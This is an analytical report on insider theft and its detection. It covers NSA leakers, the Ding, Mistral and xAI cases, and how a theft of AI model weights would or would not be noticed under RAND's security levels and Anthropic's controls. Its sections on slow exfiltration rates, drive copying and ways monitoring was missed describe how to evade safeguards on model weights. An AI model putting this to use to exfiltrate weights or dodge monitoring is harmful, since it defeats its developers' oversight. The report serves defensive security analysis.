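An agency can't recognise unusual copying unless it knows what is usual. Someone reviewing records of removable media has to check whether each person was allowed to copy anything, and whether they copied more than their job explains. Without a reliable list of authorised people, the reviewer can't make the first check, because an unauthorised transfer looks the same as a legitimate one by somebody missing from the list.

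The lack of a list also makes it hard to judge the total amount of copying, because:

expected transfers = number of authorised agents × usual transfers per agent

If each agent makes ten transfers a week, an agency with 100 agents should expect about 1,000, so 1,500 in one week would be worth investigating. If the agency knows only that it has between 80 and 160 agents, an ordinary week could have anything from 800 to 1,600 transfers, and 1,500 would look normal. The government blacked out the real numbers, so these are invented.

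An agency can also look for unusual copying without a list, by logging every device that someone plugs in and comparing each person's copying with their own past behaviour. The public version of the audit does not show how much of this the NSA did. These comparisons work best when behaviour changes suddenly, so someone who has copied a little every month since before the logging began may look normal.

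By March 2014 the NSA had a new list of data transfer agents. Pho continued taking material home for another year, and Martin's newest dated NSA documents are from 2014. No public document identifies either man as a data transfer agent. If they were not agents, any copying they did onto removable media at the NSA after March 2014 was apparently unauthorised. The agency could have found it by comparing the list with its logs, if it logged such copying.

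### The NSA's reply

The NSA accepted the auditors' recommendations but objected to some of their wording. The auditors had written that the deputy chief information officer said the agency was more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks and planning how to reduce them. Gregory Smithberger, the chief information officer, asked them to describe the agency's approach as tactical and urgent instead. The auditors agreed that the NSA had been reacting to an emergency, but they kept the sentence. The agency had not assessed the risks to its operating environment until April 2016, almost three years into the programme.

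Smithberger also complained that the draft implied the NSA could eliminate the risk from insiders, which he said was not feasible. The auditors agreed that nobody could eliminate it, and the House Intelligence Committee said the same in its review. Smithberger called the agency's progress over a short time "a good news story".

His first argument explains why the NSA started work in the summer of 2013 without a proper plan, but not why it counted partly finished initiatives as complete two years later. His second argument is true of any organisation, but the auditors had criticised the NSA for not knowing how many people had dangerous kinds of access, which an agency can find out, rather than for falling short of perfection.

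### How far the audit bears on Martin and Pho

The published audit is heavily redacted. It omits the numbers of privileged users and data transfer agents, and FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the government had blacked out all three formal recommendations. Readers can still gather their general meaning from other passages, where the auditors urge the NSA to monitor all administrators, approve access consistently and check regularly how many privileged users and agents it needs.

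The auditors tested the controls in place in the first half of 2016, when Pho's removals had been over for about a year and Martin was probably taking documents from a Pentagon office. They did not explain how either man removed anything. Their account of the lost lists is more useful for the earlier period, because it shows that in mid-2013, when both men were active, the NSA could not identify who was authorized to do the kind of copying the two men may have been doing.

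The audit does not show how well the NSA controlled copying in the 1990s, when Martin began taking material. He reportedly took paper first, and even a perfect list of data transfer agents would not have helped the NSA notice somebody carrying out printouts.

### Checks at the exit

A thief who copies or prints secrets still has to get them out of the building. The most detailed public description of the NSA's exit checks comes from anonymous sources in The Daily Beast's *Elite Hackers* (2017). The article draws on interviews with two former TAO employees and a third person who had worked directly with the unit, all of whom described conditions up to 2015.

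One former employee said there were "no bag checks or anything" when people left his building. The other said there were metal detectors, but "nobody cared what came out". The third source, who had visited TAO's facilities, described the bag checks as random and weak, and said a thumb drive in somebody's pocket was "going to get out".

The sources also described weak controls on the computers. TAO had reduced the number of USB drives after Snowden, but the first employee had still used several. He said most of the unit's hackers knew how to move anything from the classified networks to the internet, even without a drive. If he was right, the separation between the two was less of an obstacle for TAO's staff than for most people with clearances.

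The three accounts differ on whether there were any bag checks, perhaps because the sources knew different buildings or different years. They agree that the checks would not have stopped a determined employee, which fits what Martin and Pho did. But former employees who talk to reporters may be the ones with complaints, and nobody has confirmed their accounts on the record. The NSA responded to the article only in general terms, saying it had built "a comprehensive and layered set of defensive measures".

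The sources saw some strengths in the agency's security. Two believed the NSA could trace a file to its origin after a breach, and one said it had increased its auditing of the system from which TAO's hackers downloaded their tools.

Even infrequent searches should be a serious danger to someone who removes material again and again. If guards search people at random, then:

chance of avoiding every search = (1 − p)ⁿ

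Here p is the chance of being searched on any one exit, and n is the number of exits with stolen material. If p is 1 percent and n is 200, which is less than one trip a week over Pho's five years, the chance of avoiding every search is about 13 percent. So if Pho made that many trips, guards who searched even one person in a hundred would probably have searched him at least once while he was carrying stolen material.

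Nobody has published how many trips either man made or whether a guard ever searched them. They may have made fewer trips with more material each time, or the searches may have been rarer than one in a hundred. Guards may also have searched bags but not pockets, as the third source's remark suggests. A bag search is much more likely to find a box of documents than a thumb drive.

Two of The Daily Beast's sources warned that excessive searching would make it harder for the NSA to recruit, and one former employee said, "It's not prison." TAO competes for programmers with private companies that do not search their staff when they leave work.

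### Reality Winner and the print records

In 2017 an agency did use its own records to identify someone who had taken a document, and it did so within days. Reality Winner was a contractor at a government facility in Georgia. The FBI agent Justin Garrick (2017), in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*, did not name her agency, but it was the NSA. He set out this sequence:

| Date in 2017 | Event |
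|---|---|
| 5 May | The agency publishes a Top Secret intelligence report internally |
| 9 May | Winner prints the report and carries it out, then mails it to a news outlet a few days later |
| 30 May | The news outlet contacts the agency about a story and gives it a copy |
| 1 June | The agency notifies the FBI |
| 3 June | Winner admits to Garrick that she printed, removed and mailed the report |

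The agency noticed that the pages in the copy looked folded or creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out by hand. Its records showed that six people had printed the report. It then examined their desk computers and found that only Winner had exchanged e-mails with the news outlet.

The records were evidently good, but nobody acted on the 9 May entry for Winner's printing until the news outlet called three weeks later. That is understandable, because on 9 May she was one of six people who had printed a report, and printing it was not suspicious in itself. The records became useful when the agency had a specific document to search for.

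Martin and Pho never gave their agencies such a document. A print log might have recorded the Top Secret emails that agents found in Martin's car, but an investigator would have needed a reason to check it. Similarly, the monitoring of his work computer helped only once the FBI had a Twitter handle. Someone who hoards documents without publishing them can therefore go unnoticed even if the logs record all of their copying.

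### The NSA's record since 2016

The NSA's inspector general has since criticised several of the same controls. Ackerman's *NSA Watchdog* (2018) described a public report in which the office found "many instances of non-compliance" with rules for protecting computers and data. The NSA lacked two-person controls for data centres and equipment rooms, and it was not scanning removable media for viruses. Defense One (2019) reported both failings again. According to ClearanceJobs' *NSA's Insider Threat Program Shows Shortcomings* (2019), they appeared in the inspector general's report for October 2018 to March 2019.

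The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) still listed the two-person controls among its outstanding problems, in almost the same words. The office had inspected 57 NSA sites between August 2014 and December 2020, and many of the problems it found occurred at more than one site. The repetition shows that the agency was slow to fix the two-person controls, which the Pentagon's auditors had already found incomplete in 2016.

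Scanning thumb drives for viruses protects the network from malicious software, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying secrets onto a drive. The failure to scan is therefore only indirectly relevant to theft. It suggests that people were using removable media without following the required procedure, and if they could skip the scan, they may also have been able to skip whatever record the procedure was supposed to create.

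A separate audit of removable media bears more directly on copying. The NSA Office of the Inspector General warned that failing to manage and monitor the data that agents import and export could compromise classified information. In 2021 it still listed significant recommendations from this audit as outstanding. The NSA said it had introduced technical and administrative controls and was improving the process, with a review due by the end of that year.

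The same 2021 report summarised an audit that Congress had ordered of the NSA's work against insider threats. The agency's security and counterintelligence organisation had 22 activities aimed directly at insider threats and five that contributed indirectly. The auditors examined some of them and found weaknesses that increased several risks, including the risk that someone would bring in or remove classified material. They said they could not give details in public.

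They did disclose that the organisation could not account for 46 percent of its confiscation forms, which contained personal information about visitors and staff. The paper forms passed through several offices and presumably recorded items guards took from people. If so, the NSA had lost some of the evidence that could have shown whether someone repeatedly broke the rules.

The inspector general's reports from 2025 are less specific. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), covering October 2024 to March 2025, mentions a short report on electronic equipment that the agency had used in ways inconsistent with its information security procedures, but does not identify the equipment.

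The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), covering the following six months, summarises an outside accounting firm's review of the agency's whole information security programme. The firm made 13 findings in five of the six areas it assessed, including protection and detection. It attributed them to managers who had not consistently carried out and enforced security policies. As of 31 May 2025, the programme did not reach the four points out of five that federal guidance requires for a programme to count as effective.

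Neither report mentions removable media or the monitoring of insiders. Both list old recommendations only by number, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the NSA has dealt with the ones on removable media. The low rating is a poor sign, but it covers the whole security programme, so the controls on copying could be better or worse than it suggests.

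## Removals from AI companies: Google, Mistral and xAI

AI companies have lost secrets through insiders too. A Google engineer uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account, and an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked one of the French developer's models. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, has accused a departing engineer of copying its trade secrets. Of the three, only the Mistral leak is known to have involved model weights.

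| | Google | Mistral | xAI (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What left | Documents on chips and data centres | Compressed model weights | Confidential information and trade secrets |
| How much | 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | One model with 70 billion parameters | No figure in xAI's account of the copying |
| Period of copying | Almost a year | Unknown | One day |
| What revealed it | An outside tip, after an internal alert had led nowhere | Publication online | xAI's review of its security logs |
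| Time from first copying to discovery | About 19 months | At most about four months | 17 days |

### Linwei Ding's uploads from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the data centres where the company trains and runs AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued at intervals until 2 May 2023. His job allowed him to read such files but not to keep private copies. The Wire China reported in its account of his trial that he had a video call in May 2022 with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that soon offered him the job of chief technology officer.

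Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files in Ding's case, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), and by 2025 they had found more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* gives the government's final figures as 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. The trial concentrated on 105 documents that prosecutors said contained trade secrets. These counts are much firmer than the 50 terabytes in Martin's case because investigators counted Google's files in Ding's account instead of estimating the amount of data on his devices.

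The seven categories of trade secrets in the indictment cover Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold them, its networking cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but not model weights. Such documents could help a rival build a system for training models, but the rival would still have to do the training itself.

Ding's uploads were also small. The 14,000 pages would take up about 1.4 gigabytes at the rate prosecutors used in Martin's case, 10,000 pages to the gigabyte. A one-terabyte set of weights would be about 700 times larger, so Google's failure to notice the uploads doesn't prove that it would have missed a copy of a large model.

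### Why Google's monitoring missed him

Google logged file transfers from its network, including Ding's, and both software and human analysts checked the logs for signs of malicious activity. At the trial, some of its security staff explained why this had not been enough. One system captured about three trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and the software that tracked uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day. Matt Linton, who helped investigate Ding, testified that Ding had copied the documents in a way that removed contextual information the monitoring software relied on to recognise them.

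Linton's explanation is more convincing. Ding uploaded 129 files on the first day, which would be roughly one in 46,500 of that day's events if the traffic in 2022 was similar. But that number might well have stood out compared with what he usually sent to a personal account in a day. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600.

The two sides disagreed about how closely Google guarded the documents. Prosecutors wrote that it restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work required them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files he copied, and that Google labelled confidential material inconsistently. Both could be right if the widely available files were mostly outside the 105. Wide access makes theft harder to detect, because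 it isn't suspicious for an engineer to open a document meant for 160,000 people.

### An alert, an affidavit and an outside tip

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded another 66 files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. That was about half as many as on his first day of uploading. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, which made the security team suspect that he was about to leave and recruit his colleagues.

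Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned Ding by video six days later. It was one in the morning in China, and Fuller testified that the room was very dark and Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding said he had no other job and was not looking for one, but he was running his own start-up, Zhisuan, and had pitched it to investors in Beijing two weeks earlier. He signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted all the confidential material he held, and Fuller closed the case.

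Martin's case suggested that an organisation's records become useful once investigators have a name to search for. Google had Ding's name on 8 December and still did not discover the earlier uploads. Its investigators may not have looked back that far, or may not have recognised what they saw. They accepted the suspect's written assurance about how much he had taken, although Google's own logs held better evidence.

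At Ding's request, a colleague scanned his badge at his American office on 4, 6 and 8 December while Ding's laptop was connecting from China. Prosecutors described a Google alert designed to detect this kind of mismatch between a badge and a computer as one of the measures that showed the company protected its secrets. The Wire China reports that Google also failed to flag this discrepancy.

Ding resigned on 26 December. Two or three days later, somebody outside the company told Google about his presentation in Beijing. The investment firm that hosted the event had published a write-up of his business the next day, so evidence of the business had been public for a month. Google suspended his network access within about an hour of the tip, searched his past activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The morning after the suspension, Ding deleted thousands of files from his work laptop,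 but the FBI later found copies in his personal account.

The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official, told The Wire China that Google's work against insider threats had been "horrific". That is harsh, since Google caught the December upload and acted quickly after the tip, but its investigators had spoken to him on a call three weeks before they understood what he had done.

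### The verdict and the sentence

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's ruling as saying that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The uploads at the centre of the case had ended months earlier, in May.

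The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today reports $25,000. By October Ding was appealing, and the State Department had imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

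Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the documents to anyone, or that he had opened them after putting them in his personal account. They did have a slide from his Beijing pitch in which he promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild the system from the 105 documents. As with Martin, the evidence that Ding took the material is much stronger than the evidence that anyone used it.

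### Mistral's leaked model

In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial models. On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that the model was his company's. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, and described the leaked copy as a quantised and watermarked version of an old model.

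Quantising a model means storing its parameters less precisely, which shrinks the file but slightly reduces the model's quality. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. At five bits per parameter, a common level of compression, it takes up about 44 gigabytes and fits on a cheap thumb drive.

Mensch wrote that his company had finished the main training of the copied model on the day it released another model, Mistral 7B (27 September 2023). The customer's employee therefore had at most about four months to make the copy. Nobody has published when the employee did so.

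Mistral's network monitoring could hardly have detected this leak, because the company had already given the weights to the customer, and the employee could copy them without touching Mistral's computers. Only the customer could have noticed, and there is no public sign that it did. A developer that shares its weights depends on the security of every recipient.

The watermark, a hidden mark in the model or its output, may have helped Mistral confirm that the copy was its own or identify the customer who leaked it. Mensch did not explain how it worked. Such a mark is useful only after a copy surfaces, and by then Mistral could do little about it. Mensch suggested on the Hugging Face page that the poster might credit Mistral, and he did not publicly demand that the files come down. His response was relaxed but realistic, since people had already downloaded the files.

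The public evidence for this case is weaker than for Ding's, because no court examined it and the explanation comes from Mistral. The claim that the leaked model was Mistral's is still credible, because Mensch had no reason to claim someone else's model and outsiders had already noticed the resemblance. He did have a reason to call the model old, since that made the loss sound smaller.

### xAI's accusations against Xuechen Li

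Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped develop and train Grok. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he had access to components across all the company's technology. xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential information and trade secrets from his work laptop to storage he personally controlled, and took steps to hide it. On the same day, he received the last of about $7 million from selling his xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

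xAI lists model weights among the things it protects as trade secrets, but that is a general description of its property and not an allegation that Li took them. Its account of the copying refers to "cutting-edge AI technologies" that could save a competitor billions of dollars, without giving a number of files or bytes.

xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of its security software's logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. If that is right, xAI found the removal without outside help, unlike Google and Mistral. But Li's last day had been 1 August, so the discovery came too late to stop him.

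The review may also have been less routine than xAI says. An engineer leaving for a direct competitor is an obvious person to check. A company suing over a trade secret benefits from describing its security as regular and thorough, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret.

xAI says that Li admitted the copying in a handwritten document and in meetings, with his lawyer present. He did not immediately respond when Bloomberg Law asked for comment. OpenAI said that he never worked there, and that it neither wanted nor possessed xAI's secrets, as Konduparty (2026) reported.

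Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted xAI a temporary restraining order on 2 September 2025. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to surrender his devices and accounts for examination, and barred him from working on generative AI at any competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its information. It was an emergency measure to protect xAI during the case and did not decide whether the allegations were true.

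Lin also gave Li a day to identify any demands he would refuse under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. She postponed deciding whether to enforce those demands anyway. A company that catches an insider may still struggle to find every copy, because the person who knows where the copies are may have a right not to answer. xAI had already complained that Li changed the password to an important account on the day it discovered the copying.

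xAI brought a separate suit against OpenAI that September, and Lin dismissed it twice. In February 2026 she found that xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). In June she dismissed a revised version for good, because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so (Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). Those rulings concerned OpenAI's conduct. They did not decide whether Li copied anything, and xAI's case against him was a separate action.

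### Why known cases cannot give a detection rate

It is tempting to take the cases in which a company noticed and work out how often companies notice. The calculation would need a number that nobody has:

detection rate = removals that the company noticed ÷ all removals

Three public cases are consistent with AI companies having suffered three removals or 300, because a removal that nobody notices doesn't lead to a court case or a statement from a chief executive.

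Companies also don't disclose everything they detect. If Ding had stopped after the 66 files in December 2023, the public might never have heard of him, because Google had closed the matter with an affidavit. Mistral explained its leak only after outsiders were already running the model. A security team that blocks an upload partway through has even less reason to announce it, so the public record omits some of the best detections as well as every theft that went unnoticed.

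The people who get caught are probably unusual in drawing attention to themselves. Ding advertised his experience with Google's technology on stage, the Miqu leaker put the files on a public website, and Martin came to the FBI's attention through strange messages to outsiders. A government that obtained a model's weights, by contrast, would have strong reason to run them secretly on its own computers.

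Delays in the known cases are also misleading because developers have had commercially valuable language models for only a few years. A removal that takes 20 years to discover, as Martin's nearly did, cannot yet be among the known cases. The delays of 17 days, four months and 19 months come only from removals discovered so far, and the average for all removals could be much longer.

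## Whether a transfer of model weights would be noticed

A developer that followed all the published advice on protecting model weights would have a much better chance of noticing a theft than the NSA had with Martin or Pho. Weights are large, a company can keep them in a few known places, and hardly anyone has a reason to copy them. But Anthropic says that no frontier company has good enough security for its most capable models, and outsiders have published few tests of existing safeguards.

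### Martin's pace applied to a model

Suppose that Martin really did take the disputed 50 terabytes, at an even pace over 20 years of 250 working days each:

50,000 gigabytes ÷ 5,000 working days = 10 gigabytes a day

At that pace, someone could copy a one-terabyte model in 100 working days, or about five months. If only a tenth of the seized data came from protected systems, the pace was 1 gigabyte a day, and copying the model would take 1,000 working days, or four years.

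Both figures are illustrations, because nobody outside the government knows how much Martin took or how fast. He may have taken nothing for months and then filled a disk in an afternoon. But amounts small enough to fit on the cheapest thumb drive can add up to a whole model. Even at the slower pace, someone could have copied one within the five years that Pho was taking material home.

One terabyte is a reasonable size to assume. RAND said in its 2024 report on securing model weights that some frontier models were already that large or larger, and it expected them to grow. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025 with its weights free to download, has about a trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte at one byte each. The leading American developers don't publish the sizes of their best models. If one of those is three terabytes, all the times above triple.

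### Thirty days on a network, half an hour on a drive

Sending a terabyte out evenly over 30 days takes surprisingly little capacity:

8,000,000 megabits ÷ 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 megabits per second

That rate, about 33 gigabytes a day, is lower than many households use to watch a film. To be noticed, the transfer would have to stand out against the developer's ordinary traffic. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), companies that run models for customers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres.

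If normal traffic were 300 gigabytes, the theft would add 11 percent. An analyst would notice the increase if traffic usually stayed within 2 percent of the forecast, but not if it swung by 30 percent between weekdays and weekends. The NSA had the same difficulty recognising unusual copying when it didn't know how many people it had authorised to copy data.

An AI developer can set a better baseline, because machines are more regular than people. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes the servers that answer users' requests as predictable, because they do one job and produce output in a consistent format. A security team can therefore compare the data leaving a server with the answers it has given. If 11 percent of that data is unexplained, that is suspicious on any day. Judging whether an NSA developer needed a particular file for his work is much harder.

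Copying weights to a portable drive avoids network limits altogether. At a write speed of 500 megabytes a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 33 minutes. To detect the theft, the developer would have to notice the drive being connected, the weights being read, or someone carrying the drive out.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual standard for judging weight security comes from the RAND report, which drew on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defines five security levels (SLs) by which attackers a system could probably stop, and lists the minimum measures each level would need.

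| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of who accessed the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few central copies, no direct reading, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on all outgoing data, no personal devices nearby |
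| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use |

RAND's security levels first address insider threats at SL3. A company at SL2 may have excellent passwords and up-to-date software but no plan for an employee like Pho. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

In 2024 RAND thought that no company could yet achieve SL5, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are a useful common language, but nobody has shown by experiment that a company with the SL4 measures would stop the attackers in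 the SL4 row.

### How the safeguards would reveal a theft

Keeping fewer copies of the weights leaves fewer places to watch. At SL2, RAND accepts that researchers may have made untracked copies, as long as the company protects them all and regularly searches for any that break its rules. At SL3, the company keeps a few copies in central locations, for example one for training and one for serving customers, and employees cannot freely make another.

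SL3 also prohibits even authorised staff from reading the weights directly. Someone can use a model by typing in text and getting text back, without opening the file of weights. RAND recommends that researchers who need more access than this work through restricted software, a system that limits how much output they receive, or in an isolated room. If a company enforces this, any attempt to read the whole file is suspicious.

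Some full copies are necessary, for instance to open a new data centre. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy and that the company record it. Any copy missing from the list of approved copies is then known to be unauthorised, a check the NSA lacked. Approval by two people is weaker if the second habitually agrees without checking, but it still leaves a record naming both.

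RAND also suggests limiting how many people have each kind of access: 100 who may run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 who may work in an isolated room, and 20 who may make copies. If a rule wrongly flagged one in a hundred of these people each month, at most 170 in total, it would produce fewer than two false alarms, and a small team could investigate every one. The same rule would produce 14,000 false alarms a month among the 1.4 million people with Top Secret clearances.

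#### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. At SL4, RAND proposes enforcing it in hardware, for example with cables that cannot carry more, and suggests a yearly total of perhaps 5 percent of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model:

1,000 gigabytes × 5 percent = 50 gigabytes a year, or about 137 megabytes a day

At the permitted rate, a full copy would take 20 years. The 30-day theft would need about 240 times that rate, so the limit would block it, and anyone monitoring the connection should easily notice the attempt.

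The experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. It is difficult to apply because a data centre that sends customers 150 gigabytes a day would exceed the limit about a thousand times over. RAND allows a company to divide its machines into several protected groups, each with its own copy and its own limit, but a busy service would need a great many groups, and the company would have to guard every extra copy.

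#### Encryption, ports and exits

Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a sealed part of the processor, which runs only approved code and releases only the model's answers. Encryption makes a copy of the stored file useless without the key, but it does less to reveal that someone has taken the copy. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips, and the existing versions did not protect against physical tampering.

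RAND's SL3 measures for removable media include disabling USB ports for unapproved devices and searching the premises for unauthorised equipment about once a month. SL4 adds removing the ports or filling them with epoxy, recording everyone who enters, and banning laptops, phones and USB sticks near the machines. A total ban makes a guard's job much easier than it reportedly was at TAO, because any thumb drive is a violation and the guard doesn't have to work out whether it contains secrets.

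A company can also plant fake weights on a server that no employee has a reason to use, and raise an alarm if anyone opens them. RAND includes these decoys at SL3, although it notes that many experts consider them ineffective. Decoys are better at catching an intruder who is exploring the network than an employee who already knows where the real weights are.

### What Anthropic says it has built

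The most detailed public account by a developer is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which the company published when it released its model Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 is Anthropic's own standard and does not correspond to RAND's SL3.

An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also limits the software that can run on its staff's computers, requires extra review of changes to sensitive code, and uses decoys. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls.

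In May 2025, Anthropic described its egress limits as "preliminary". They restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights, which makes a model's large size an advantage to the defender. The company can block unusual traffic if it sees it. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected, which implies that they were not yet low enough. It has not published the limits.

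Anthropic wrote that setting the limits also forced it to understand how data leaves its internal systems, and that this improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions.

The standard has a large gap for this comparison. It covers "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people without access to the systems that process model weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. An employee needs no special skill to count as a sophisticated insider. Pho, a developer who took home material from his own unit, would probably have counted as one.

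Anthropic widened this exclusion in the same month it activated the standard. According to Anthropic (2026), its policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the version of 14 May 2025 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them. Such insiders still need a second person's approval and their access is still logged, but Anthropic does not promise that these measures would stop them.

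Anthropic had not closed the gap by the summer of 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that the company's August risk report still put sophisticated insiders and state hackers using previously unknown software flaws out of scope. Anthropic said its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough and that it was investing heavily to improve it. The admission is credible because it does the company no commercial good.

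By April 2026 Anthropic had begun two "moonshot" research projects on stronger security. The company removed some details from the public version of its safety roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections (Anthropic, 2026). The reason is sound, but without those details outsiders have to take much of the company's progress on trust.

### What outsiders have tested

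By May 2025, outside auditors had examined the initial design of Anthropic's new controls and suggested important improvements. The company had also passed the audits needed for several general security certificates. But an audit of a design does not show how the finished controls perform, and a general certificate does not show whether a company would notice someone copying a terabyte of weights. Anthropic also regularly hires specialists to simulate attacks on its systems and look for weaknesses, but it did not publish the results.

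On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported a more direct assessment, from security reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at SL3. Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

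Anthropic's objection is serious. Outsiders cannot see most of the measures that would reveal a copy, such as access logs and alarms, so the reviewers may have missed some. They may also have credited the companies with measures that work badly in practice. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart similarly estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She presented this as a personal estimate and said that no developer had stated its level publicly.

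*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tests a way to tell whether a hacked server is leaking weights through its answers to users. The detector repeats a request on a trusted machine and compares the two answers. Uncompromised machines sometimes give different answers because of tiny differences in their arithmetic, so one mismatch is weak evidence of a leak. The detector therefore adds up the evidence from many answers, and it limits the total chance of a false alarm, however long it runs.

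This detector is the right kind of tool against a patient thief, whose activity on any single day looks normal. The researchers tested it on four models and two kinds of attack. The limit on false alarms holds only if normal traffic keeps behaving like the traffic they used to set up the detector, and a laboratory test cannot show how it would perform on a company's live service. The detector also cannot catch someone copying weights onto a portable drive. One of the researchers, Keri Warr, works at Anthropic, so at least one developer is taking the problem seriously.

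According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in 2026 to use models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider told Anthropic about it in April, and the company then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

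The incident does not show that Anthropic would miss a theft of weights, because nobody took any and using a model is much less conspicuous than copying one. But it resembles the cases of Martin and of Linwei Ding at Google, in which the organisation acted quickly once an outsider told it where to look.

### The pessimistic argument from the NSA cases

The NSA had vetted staff, separate networks and guarded buildings, but Martin and Pho still removed material for years. AI companies have weaker vetting and serve customers over the internet, so one argument is that they will also fail to detect theft.

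RAND's levels seem to strengthen this argument. SL5, the level that RAND thought nobody could reach, requires, among other things, protection equivalent to the rules for TS/SCI material. Martin and Pho both took TS/SCI material home. An AI company could therefore spend years working to meet the official standard and still have an insider take its most valuable files.

A company also can't count on colleagues to raise the alarm. RAND cites a Defense Department report on cases in which employees were convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of them, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, but in most cases apparently nobody had.

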